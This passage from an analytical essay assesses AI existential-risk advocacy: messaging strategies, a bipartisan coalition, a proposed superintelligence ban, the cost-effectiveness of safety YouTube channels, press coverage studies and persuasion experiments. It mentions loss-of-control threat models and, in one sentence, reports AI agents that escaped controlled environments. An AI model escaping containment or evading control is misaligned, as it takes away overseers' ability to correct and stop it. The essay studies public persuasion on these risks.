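He disagrees with MIRI most about fear. MIRI wants politicians to understand that their children would die. He prefers to say that people could lose control of their future, like a herd of cows whose fate depends on the farmer. He thinks terrified people find it harder to see a problem clearly, and that a movement built around doom tends to reward the highest estimates of it and overlook solutions. He also worries that stories about all-powerful AI encourage some people to build it first. He expects people to lose control gradually, to many systems, so his calmer tone doesn't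 hide a more frightening view.

The Czech debate seemed to him slightly more sensible than the English one, and he thought his interviews might have helped. But he turned down most requests, so he may simply have talked to the better journalists. A stronger test would count the mistakes in Czech articles before and after his interviews, and do the same for a similar country where nobody had tried this. Sherman's approach needs a test of whether people who see an advertisement contact their representatives more often than similar people who don't, as they should if marketing works.

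### Bringing left and right together

The Future of Life Institute puts extinction alongside problems people already have. Its 2026 statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, came out of a January meeting in New Orleans. It begins with a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions. One of its five themes is keeping humans in charge. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported in March that the declaration's backers included Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups.

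A union official or a pastor can sign such a declaration without accepting any claim about superintelligence. This makes the coalition larger, but it also makes a signature weak evidence that the signer fears losing control of AI. According to its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, the Future of Life Institute is also helping Florida's state agencies train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from companion chatbots. That work may protect children, but it would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence. To show that putting present harms first helps with existential risk, the institute would need evidence that people who joined because of jobs or chatbots later supported limits on superintelligence.

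On 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned, the institute gathered its coalition in a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) put the audience at nearly 300. Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape human control. Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke next and said, "We're not doomers." Religious leaders, Hollywood actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

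Sanders and Bannon both attacked the wealth and power of technology executives, but they disagreed about China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. Bannon also told the audience to send Chinese nationals home from American laboratories.

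This is a serious disagreement for anyone who wants a worldwide halt. Soares told Exame that the United States and China should track advanced chips as they would nuclear material, and that an agreement between the two would be enough to stop everyone else. Bannon's plan might slow China's laboratories, but it would also make it harder to get inspectors into Chinese data centres, because Beijing would have little reason to let them in.

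In TheBlaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative writer found it easy to share the fears Sanders had expressed in a newspaper article. He noted that the article offered no real policy proposals, and suspected that he and Sanders would soon disagree about solutions. People can easily agree on fears before they discuss policies. Cross-party outreach will have succeeded when Republicans and Democrats vote for the same limits on advanced AI.

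They were a long way from that in September. The day before the assembly, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would let China win. The House was preparing to vote that week on a narrower bill, which would protect households from the energy costs of new data centres but do nothing to keep AI under control. The planned vote is some evidence that legislators respond sooner to present harms.

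### A ban or a smaller law

Eight days after the assembly, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

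Sanders gave a reason close to MIRI's when he asked whether people really wanted a superintelligence that could act "independently of human control". A permanent ban is closer to Yampolskiy's position than to MIRI's, but the difference may not matter much for now, since a later Congress could repeal the ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supported the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which also fits MIRI's position.

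In October, Soares called for governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). He said researchers should concentrate on specialised systems instead, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. Under this proposal, regulators would have to decide when a specialised system had become general, which is difficult because a model trained for one job may turn out to be good at others.

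The bill, sponsored by two progressives, has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. A Republican co-sponsor would be an early sign of progress. Even if the bill passed, the ban would work only if officials could detect and stop prohibited training runs, including those outside the United States. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls for that purpose.

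In September, ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing the agents that had escaped from controlled environments. They asked for less than Sanders did, and the group included members of both parties. A narrow law could also give regulators staff and experience they would need to enforce a halt. MIRI fears that such laws will be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, but its strategy does not support this with examples from other dangerous technologies. A fair test of a narrow law would be whether it ever made a company delay or cancel a training run.

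Both sides could support a law requiring companies to report where their large clusters of chips are. The rule would be modest enough that Congress might pass it, and it would provide part of the off-switch that MIRI asked for in 2024.

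## How many people were reached, at what cost, and what the press reported

Most figures for a campaign's reach are view counts, which treat a person who leaves a video after thirty seconds the same as one who stays for two hours. Viewer-minutes distinguish the two by counting each minute that each person watches.

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen used viewer-minutes to compare YouTube channels about AI safety. Chen's organisation, the charity funding platform Manifund, had paid for some of these videos, and Abramovitch chooses some of its grants. They took their model from GiveWell, which estimates how much good health charities do per dollar. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, gave a formula for weighted viewer-minutes, which he then divided by cost:

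views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm ÷ cost

Qa stands for the quality of the audience and Qf for the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video gets an important point across. Qm stands for the "alignment" of the message (unrelated to AI alignment), meaning how closely it matches what the rater wants viewers to hear.

### From views to minutes per dollar

Abramovitch wrote a program to collect the views and length of every video on a channel. He assumed, based on talking to creators, that people watch 33% of a video on average, but used a channel's own data if its creator sent any. He had guessed 50% for the channel AI Species until its maker, Drew Spartz, told him that 30% to 35% was more realistic.

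He includes a fair salary for unpaid workers in his costs, because otherwise a channel would look cheap while its host lived on savings. He subtracts any income from advertisers and sponsors.

In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a reader estimated the cost-effectiveness of *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. The film had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is about 4.56 million viewer-minutes (507,000 × 27 × ⅓). Taking the film's $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute as its cost gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting.

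The reader didn't know whether the prize had covered Shepherd's expenses and time. If the true cost was $60,000, the figure falls to 76. If people watched a fifth of the film rather than a third, it falls to 137. So the figure is useful for telling a very cheap film from a very expensive one, but not for choosing between two films that score 150 and 230.

### Who decides what a viewer is worth

Abramovitch set Qa at 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for people with more money, influence or relevant talent. He expected most audiences to score between 1 and 10. For Qf, he compared each video with the average video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to explain AI safety on YouTube. Someone who values two minutes of another video as much as one minute of Miles's average video should give the other video 0.5.

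Qm runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a donor most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much. A video calling for a pause would score 0.5, and one urging companies to build AI as fast as possible would score −1.

Qa and Qf can each vary a thousandfold within the ranges Abramovitch called normal, so the weights can easily matter more than the viewing data. He valued a minute of Miles's videos at 60 times a minute of The Inside View, Michaël Trazzi's interview channel. Trazzi replied that his second most watched video was an interview with Miles, and estimated that the channel deserved a combined weight of 2.7 instead of Abramovitch's 0.2.

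Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers came to mind. Nearly everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. But Abramovitch had met most of the respondents at a San Francisco workspace and a social event, which he acknowledged biased the answers towards people in AI safety. It is easier in such places to find people who were influenced by a video than people who watched it and forgot it.

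His general reply was that anyone who disagrees can copy the spreadsheet and enter other weights. That makes the method open, but two donors can rank the same channels differently, and viewing data can't settle which of them is right. A campaign to persuade members of Congress would need very different audience weights from one meant to find future researchers, whom Abramovitch particularly wanted to reach.

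### What the money bought

Abramovitch found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. The best value came from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes and from two channels that earn money, AI Species and the AI interview podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Long podcasts and very short clips generally did worse.

He compared this with paying for attention directly. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing YouTube video would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 after he tripled the figure because the viewers are mostly American. The channels look cheaper, but part of their lead comes from the weights. On the other hand, the prices for paid attention leave out the cost of making anything to show.

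The Cognitive Revolution's result also depends heavily on how the formula treats income. Abramovitch put the podcast's costs at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, so he divided its minutes by the difference, $250,000. If the podcast had broken even, he would have been dividing by zero. He acknowledged that a channel which makes money "somewhat breaks" the formula.

Michael Dickens, another reader, ranked the channels by plain views per dollar. The table shows his figures beside the costs Abramovitch used.

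| Channel | Cost | Views per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 for one video, including staff time | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000, including a year of Spartz's time | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | $500,000, an estimate | 35 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million, assuming $100,000 a year for ten years | 7 |
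| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

Shapira's Doom Debates came last of all, at 1 view per dollar.

Some of these entries are doubtful. Trazzi pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's 17 million views were for its whole YouTube channel, and that its podcast had only about 1 million. Counting only the podcast would cut the institute's figure from 35 to 2. Abramovitch replied that he had meant to measure the whole channel and that the institute had not yet sent him its data. If the whole channel is counted, however, the $500,000 cost is probably too low, because about 12 million of the views went to three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war.

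Miles disputed his entry too, saying he had received about $300,000 in grants, not $1 million, and that people had watched his channel for 46 million minutes, not 32 million. He also estimated 97 million minutes for videos he made with Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Before weighting, Abramovitch's numbers give 32 minutes per dollar and Miles's give 479. Miles's figure is too high because it leaves out his unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent. Still, the estimates for one of the best-known people in the field differ fifteenfold, so the rest of the list must be very rough too.

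The conclusion about Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, is more reliable. It had the most views of any channel on the list but came eighth both before and after weighting, because it had spent more than all the others combined. AI in Context, however, ranks high because of a single hit video. Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, warned readers to expect its later videos to do less well.

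### Who pays

Much of the money comes from effective altruists. Abramovitch traced $2.8 million of Rational Animations' grants to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and $400,000 to the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, funded Miles. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and Trazzi received a Manifund grant for his clips. The Future of Life Institute supports its own podcast and a small channel, Siliconversations.

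Donors also fund Doom Debates. Shapira (2026) describes a show that began on a couch in an Airbnb and now has a full-time producer, releases up to three episodes a week and takes donations through Manifund. He wants to help millions of people see superintelligence as an imminent danger. Shapira preferred to count the chance that the show would keep growing, and Dickens, who had ranked it last, thought most of its value lay in that chance. Shapira added that the method favours older projects, because young ones spend money up front on results that come later. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict some. He was right to leave it out of a measure of past results, but a donor deciding whom to fund next year still has to guess at it.

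For the same reason, the list doesn't show the likely return on a new channel. The channels on it survived long enough for somebody to notice them. Another reader observed that a fair estimate for the whole approach would include the money spent on channels that failed.

### Minutes, emails and advertisements

A person can watch a video to the end without understanding it, believing it or acting on it. Abramovitch agreed that his real goal was to get people to think, change careers, protest and write to governments. He defended minutes watched as a rough proxy for engagement, and asked when a video under a minute long had ever led anyone to act.

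Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed measuring successful "calls to action" per view instead of minutes. His best example is a Siliconversations video from May 2025 that urged viewers to email their representatives using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. People sent more than 2,000 emails after at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to, led to far fewer emails.

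The difference is large, since even 2,000 emails from the larger video would have been only one for every 700 views. But Siliconversations spent the whole video asking viewers to send emails, so the comparison mostly shows that people send more emails when asked directly. It doesn't show that either audience understood the argument better, or that any representative acted differently. Trazzi thought it would be short-sighted to count only immediate actions, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

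Counting minutes also gives each viewer of a long video more weight than each viewer of a short clip. One reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, but the hour-long video would get more viewer-minutes (240 million versus 200 million). Abramovitch wasn't sure which he preferred. If the first minute teaches a newcomer more than the sixtieth, as seems likely, his formula undervalues clips.

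Spartz offered counterevidence from the advertising market. Advertisers pay roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video, and 10 to 100 times less for short ones. Since advertisers presumably know which viewers buy things, Spartz inferred that makers of short clips have little influence over their audiences. He has a stake in this conclusion because he makes long videos, and buying a product isn't much like worrying about extinction. Still, advertisers have a reason to judge influence accurately, because they lose money when they guess wrong.

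Some podcasts buy views through advertisements. Trazzi suspected this when an episode had, say, 20,000 views and 50 likes, a ratio he put at 20 to 40 times below normal. Abramovitch replied that the cost already includes the advertisements, so a channel that buys useless views will score badly. That works if he knows how long the extra viewers stayed. If he has to assume that viewers watched 33% of each episode, then somebody who leaves an hour-long episode after a few seconds is counted as watching for 20 minutes. Trazzi said people watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts on average, which suggests that the 33% assumption overstates how long people watch long interviews, even without advertisements.

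### What newspapers printed

Attention to newspapers is harder to measure. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which has tried to inform the public mainly through traditional media, claimed 254 minutes of attention per dollar before weighting. The calculation assumed that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one, and it estimated the number of readers mostly from circulation. The founder admitted that the estimate of the audience might be too high. It almost certainly is, because many people who get a newspaper never reach a given page.

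Academic researchers have mostly counted articles instead. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch by 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites. Software sorted 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation each described. For example, a sentence about artists warning people against AI images is labelled "Warning", with the artists as the speaker.

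The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little more than sixfold. (The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which these figures don't support.) Google may favour recent pages in its search results, so the true rise could be somewhat smaller. The share of coverage taken up by warnings tripled.

Two coders each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it to identify what the danger was. One found 23 sentences about existential risk before and 33 after, and the other found 21 and 35. On average, the share rose from about 11% to 17%, although some of the rise may be chance because the samples were small. Other fears grew faster, as journalists wrote more about fraud, cheating and unspecified "AI risks", so existential risk fell from about a third to about a quarter of the sentences that presented AI as a source of danger.

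The share of AI articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of human tasks, stayed at about 1.9%. But the total number of AI articles grew so much that the number mentioning it rose from 15 to 100. An ordinary reader would have come across the idea far more often, though someone who read only AI news would have noticed no change.

The study ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. It therefore covers the Future of Life Institute's open letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, but almost none of the reaction to the statement.

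Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify and classify the negative effects of AI, which appeared in 16,312 articles. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of those, or roughly 1,200 articles, under 3% of the full collection. Half of the 16,312 articles mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Of the six categories they analysed, only environmental risks (1.86%) appeared less often than existential ones.

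Allaham and colleagues concluded that journalists care more about harms people can already see than about what public figures say about superintelligence. That seems right for the years they studied, but their data end before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to what newspapers printed in the autumn of 2026.

The share of articles mentioning existential risk varied somewhat by region. It was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). The most striking figure, 23.1% for right-wing outlets in Australia and its neighbours, is based on very few articles, possibly as few as three out of 13.

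In a test on 1,060 harms that people had already classified, GPT-4o put about 15% in plainly wrong categories. Allaham and colleagues kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples, and existential risk met that threshold. The 7.24% figure is still only approximate. The category is also broad, and includes losing control of AI systems in ways that lead to war.

Neither study shows what readers took in. Each article counts once, whether it leads with extinction or mentions it only in the last paragraph, and however many people read it. Ryazanov and colleagues also removed 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, nearly a third of what they had collected. That makes sense for studying what journalists write, but a study of readers would need to include the copies, because an agency story about Hinton carried by twenty websites may reach twenty audiences.

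How researchers define a risk can also change the ranking. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and sorted the harms using a different list of categories. Environmental harm, which had come last in the global study, was part of the largest category here because the new list combines it with economic harm. That category led in left-leaning US outlets, while right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious people misusing AI. The articles come from the same database and months as the global sample, so the two studies are not independent evidence about the press.

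Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how people make sense of AI, not how often they encounter a particular fear. They used software to group millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 into topics, then discussed the topics with AI professionals in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three recurring debates: whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge as systems grow, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down AI development.

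Anthis and colleagues designed their study to build a theory, not to estimate how common talk of extinction is. They think nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on frames they already have, which suggests a difficulty for those warning about AI. People may hear Soares's view, that superintelligence could be good but nobody yet knows how to build it safely, simply as a vote for "slow down". The interviews are only indirect evidence of this, since everyone interviewed worked in AI, and a newspaper reader who has never thought about the subject may have no frame to fall back on.

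## Experiments on whether warnings change minds

Counts of views and articles show how often people came across a warning, but researchers have to question those people to learn whether it changed their minds. They either ask the same people the same questions before and after a film, article or talk, or run a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different material and compare the groups. Most of these studies have found a modest rise in worry that day, but very few researchers have checked how much of it remained later.

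### Four essays and a placebo

In September 2016, Scott Alexander was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether any existing ones were better. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to participate, especially those who thought the subject was stupid. More than 3,000 people took part.

For *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, published on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander assigned each reader one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous: a long explainer from the website Wait But Why, Alexander's own draft in question-and-answer form, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, a placebo, was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names. Of the readers, 70% said they had finished their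 essay.

He had decided in advance to judge the essays by one question, which asked people to rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. The four warnings did better than the placebo by more than chance would explain, but all five groups averaged between 5 and 6 afterward, so no warning can have done better than the placebo by a full point.

Alexander found no significant difference among the four warnings. Cantor's essay was about a fifth as long as the others and several readers complained that it was dry, yet it did nearly as well on the day. The experiment could have missed small differences, but a campaigner might reasonably conclude that getting people to read something matters more than finding the perfect text.

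Readers also rated separate steps of the argument. They already thought it likely that human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years, and their average rating stayed at 7.3. Their average rating for a superintelligence turning hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8. They were most doubtful that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 (5.7, rising to 5.9) and that it would become superintelligent within a year (4.8, rising to 5.2).

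However, people can believe AI is dangerous without being concerned about it. A reader who went through the data found four people who gave the maximum score to AI arriving this century, turning hostile and defeating humanity, but then rated their own concern at 1 or 2. They may have been joking, or thought nobody could do anything about it.

Another reader suspected that some of the rise was politeness. People who have just read an argument may feel they should agree with it a little, particularly if they like the blogger who gave it to them. Alexander had partly guarded against this by asking only about half of the participants the questions before they read. The rest had no earlier answer to raise, and the two halves gave similar results. But Carroll's essay gave its readers no warning to agree with, so comparing the groups doesn't remove this problem.

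### Articles and videos in 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory tested material that ordinary people might come across. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes its first study, which recruited 500 American and Dutch residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each person read or watched one of ten items, with 50 people per item and no placebo. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

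The Observatory also asked people to rank the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. It counted an item as effective if someone ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. On average 40% of participants did so, from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The Observatory put anyone who ranked AI lower in the same "no effect" category as people who hadn't changed their answer. The score could therefore never be negative, and it would have been above zero even if people had changed their rankings at random.

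In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items, and also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Change in average probability of extinction (percentage points) | Change in average concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TIME, article by Yudkowsky | +11 | +1.3 |
| CNN | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC | +9 | +1.3 |
| The Economist | about +8 | +1.5 |
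| Fox News, video | about +8 | +0.7 |
| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about +4 | +0.9 |

Yudkowsky proposed air strikes on data centres in this article. People who already worried about AI had argued over whether it would put outsiders off, and these 50 readers are some evidence that it didn't, at least in their beliefs about extinction. But they were paid survey participants, whereas an ordinary reader who disliked the first paragraph could stop reading.

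The Observatory suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 62% for the Fox News video and 55% for the Fox News article. On the ranking measure, The Economist scored highest at 52%, followed by CNBC, CNN and Yudkowsky's article at 48% each, while the Fox items scored about 30%.

The two TIME articles are a problem for this explanation, because they came from the same magazine and one raised the average probability almost three times as much as the other. The groups were also small, with 50 people per item, and The Economist led CNN on the ranking measure by two people. Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than Americans overall, as a commenter on the first study warned, so Fox might have done much better with its own viewers. To test trust properly, researchers would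 have to give people the same article attributed to different sources, as Hovland and Weiss did in 1951.

Readers of the first study similarly disagreed about why a CNN video featuring Stephen Hawking did especially well. One credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that most of the clip is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results.

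### What random assignment fixes

When an experiment asks people to estimate the chance of extinction before and after a ten-minute film about it, three problems tend to make the film look more effective than it is. Participants can easily guess which way the researchers hope their answers will move. Simply spending ten minutes thinking about extinction might also raise their estimates. And people who volunteer because the subject interests them may be easier to persuade than people who don't volunteer. However, some participants repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which can hide a real change of mind.

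A comparison group shows how much of the rise would have happened anyway. If scores rise by seven points among people who watch the film and by three among similar people who watch something irrelevant, the film accounts for four points. Random assignment makes the two groups similar because it spreads political views, education and prior interest evenly between them, apart from chance differences.

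Random assignment can't make volunteers resemble the general public. It also doesn't help if more people drop out of one group than the other, which was a risk in Alexander's experiment because he had told readers to stop if they were bored. If the readers who found a warning tiresome left without answering, the ones who remained would make it look persuasive.

These differences in design make the effect sizes hard to compare. Alexander's and the Observatory's questions about concern are the easiest to compare because their scales are almost the same length. His readers moved by 0.5 points and the Observatory's by 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the gap is probably real, because 60% of Alexander's readers already knew the AI debate fairly well, and those who knew only a little moved by 0.8. Some of it may come from the Observatory's lack of a placebo.

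A much larger study points in the same direction. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, researchers showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people and found that stories of future catastrophe raised concern. But in the message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), existential risk was the theme least able to mobilise people to act.

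### Soares at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and 13 minutes answering questions from the audience. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

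About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. These figures are midpoints, because people chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, better describes the change. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

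Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The rise of about six points is almost the same as in the Observatory's first study, but this is a coincidence, because the Observatory asked only about extinction and without that condition.

Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move up or down. The arithmetic is right, and it makes random wavering a very poor explanation. But people who wanted to be agreeable after an evening with Soares would also have moved upwards, so the ratio can't be used to separate persuasion from politeness. Answers were anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to be polite a little. The organisers had no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator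 wrote the paper, though they list most of these limitations in it.

The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, so the results exclude anyone who left because they were unimpressed.

The most interesting result concerns how much people already knew. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

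| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups started from similar estimates, so the experts didn't fail to raise theirs simply because they were already near the top of the scale. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimate, and Kestin and Soares rightly call the evidence for a downward trend weak. It could also be luck that none raised theirs. If experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who knew "a great deal", there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would.

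The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, which is a flaw. People whose views had changed a lot may have concluded that they couldn't have known much before, and people who heard nothing new may have felt like experts. Asking beforehand would have avoided this.

Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares treat this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but people often feel surer of a subject after listening to one persuasive advocate for an hour. At the 2023 Munk Debate, where the sceptics had equal time, the audience moved three percentage points toward the sceptics.

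### The Doomsday packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether people think differently about AI after reading that a model "thinks" and "decides", compared with a version of the same text that avoids human terms. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five packets of articles. After they excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test, 815 people remained.

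One packet, "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. The researchers included it to check that a single sitting could change anyone's views. The 97 people who read it became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe.

Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the question about society, the factor was about 147,000, meaning that the hypothesis that views changed predicted the answers that many times better than the hypothesis that they didn't. This is overwhelming evidence that the answers changed, but it doesn't measure how much they changed. For safety testing, the factor was about 37.

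The claim Soares and Yampolskiy most want people to accept is that humans could lose control of AI. Readers were shown statements of this claim, such as that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. They had a gloomier view of AI afterwards, but it is unclear whether they thought it any harder to control.

The result for safety testing is also less secure than its Bayes factor suggests, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading. If the later questions tended to draw more doubtful answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. Comparing the Doomsday readers with readers of the other four packets, who answered the same two sets of questions, would deal with this problem. Hou and colleagues assigned people to packets at random, but for the Doomsday packet they reported only the change from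 each reader's earlier answers. They have published the data, so someone else could make the comparison.

Comparing the human-sounding packets with the plain ones, the researchers found moderate evidence that the wording had no effect on 12 of their 13 measures, including how much people blamed the developer and how much they blamed the AI. Zitron objected in Bartlett's debate to making "the AI" the subject of the sentence, and he may have been right that it is inaccurate. A single reading in either style doesn't seem to change whom people hold responsible, but years of reading such sentences might.

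### Experts who read the arguments

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried short readings on people who work in AI. He emailed 1,090 of them, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Survey software assigned each person at random to one of four texts:

- an excerpt by Russell on why alignment is hard
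- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future
- a WIRED article about AI that doesn't mention existential risk, for comparison

Before and after reading, people said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Answers shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no clear effect from any of the texts. Readers thought Russell's excerpt was the most plausible.

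Field's survey was too small to support his interpretation of this result, that experts hold firm worldviews and are hard to shift. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. By a common rule of thumb, groups of that size give a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations, or about one point on his five-point scale. Accounting for each person's earlier answer would help somewhat, but the survey would still probably have missed a change as small as the one Alexander measured.

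Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. Among his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation is weak, and worry could instead lead people to read about safety. Field tested his idea more directly by randomly assigning readings to people, and found little support for it.

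*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a forecasting tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

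A smaller project, described by Rosenberg (2025) in the journal *Risk Analysis*, followed in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worrier 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they had heard in the project. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. If they were right, the public warnings had made them slightly less pessimistic.

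### How long the change lasts

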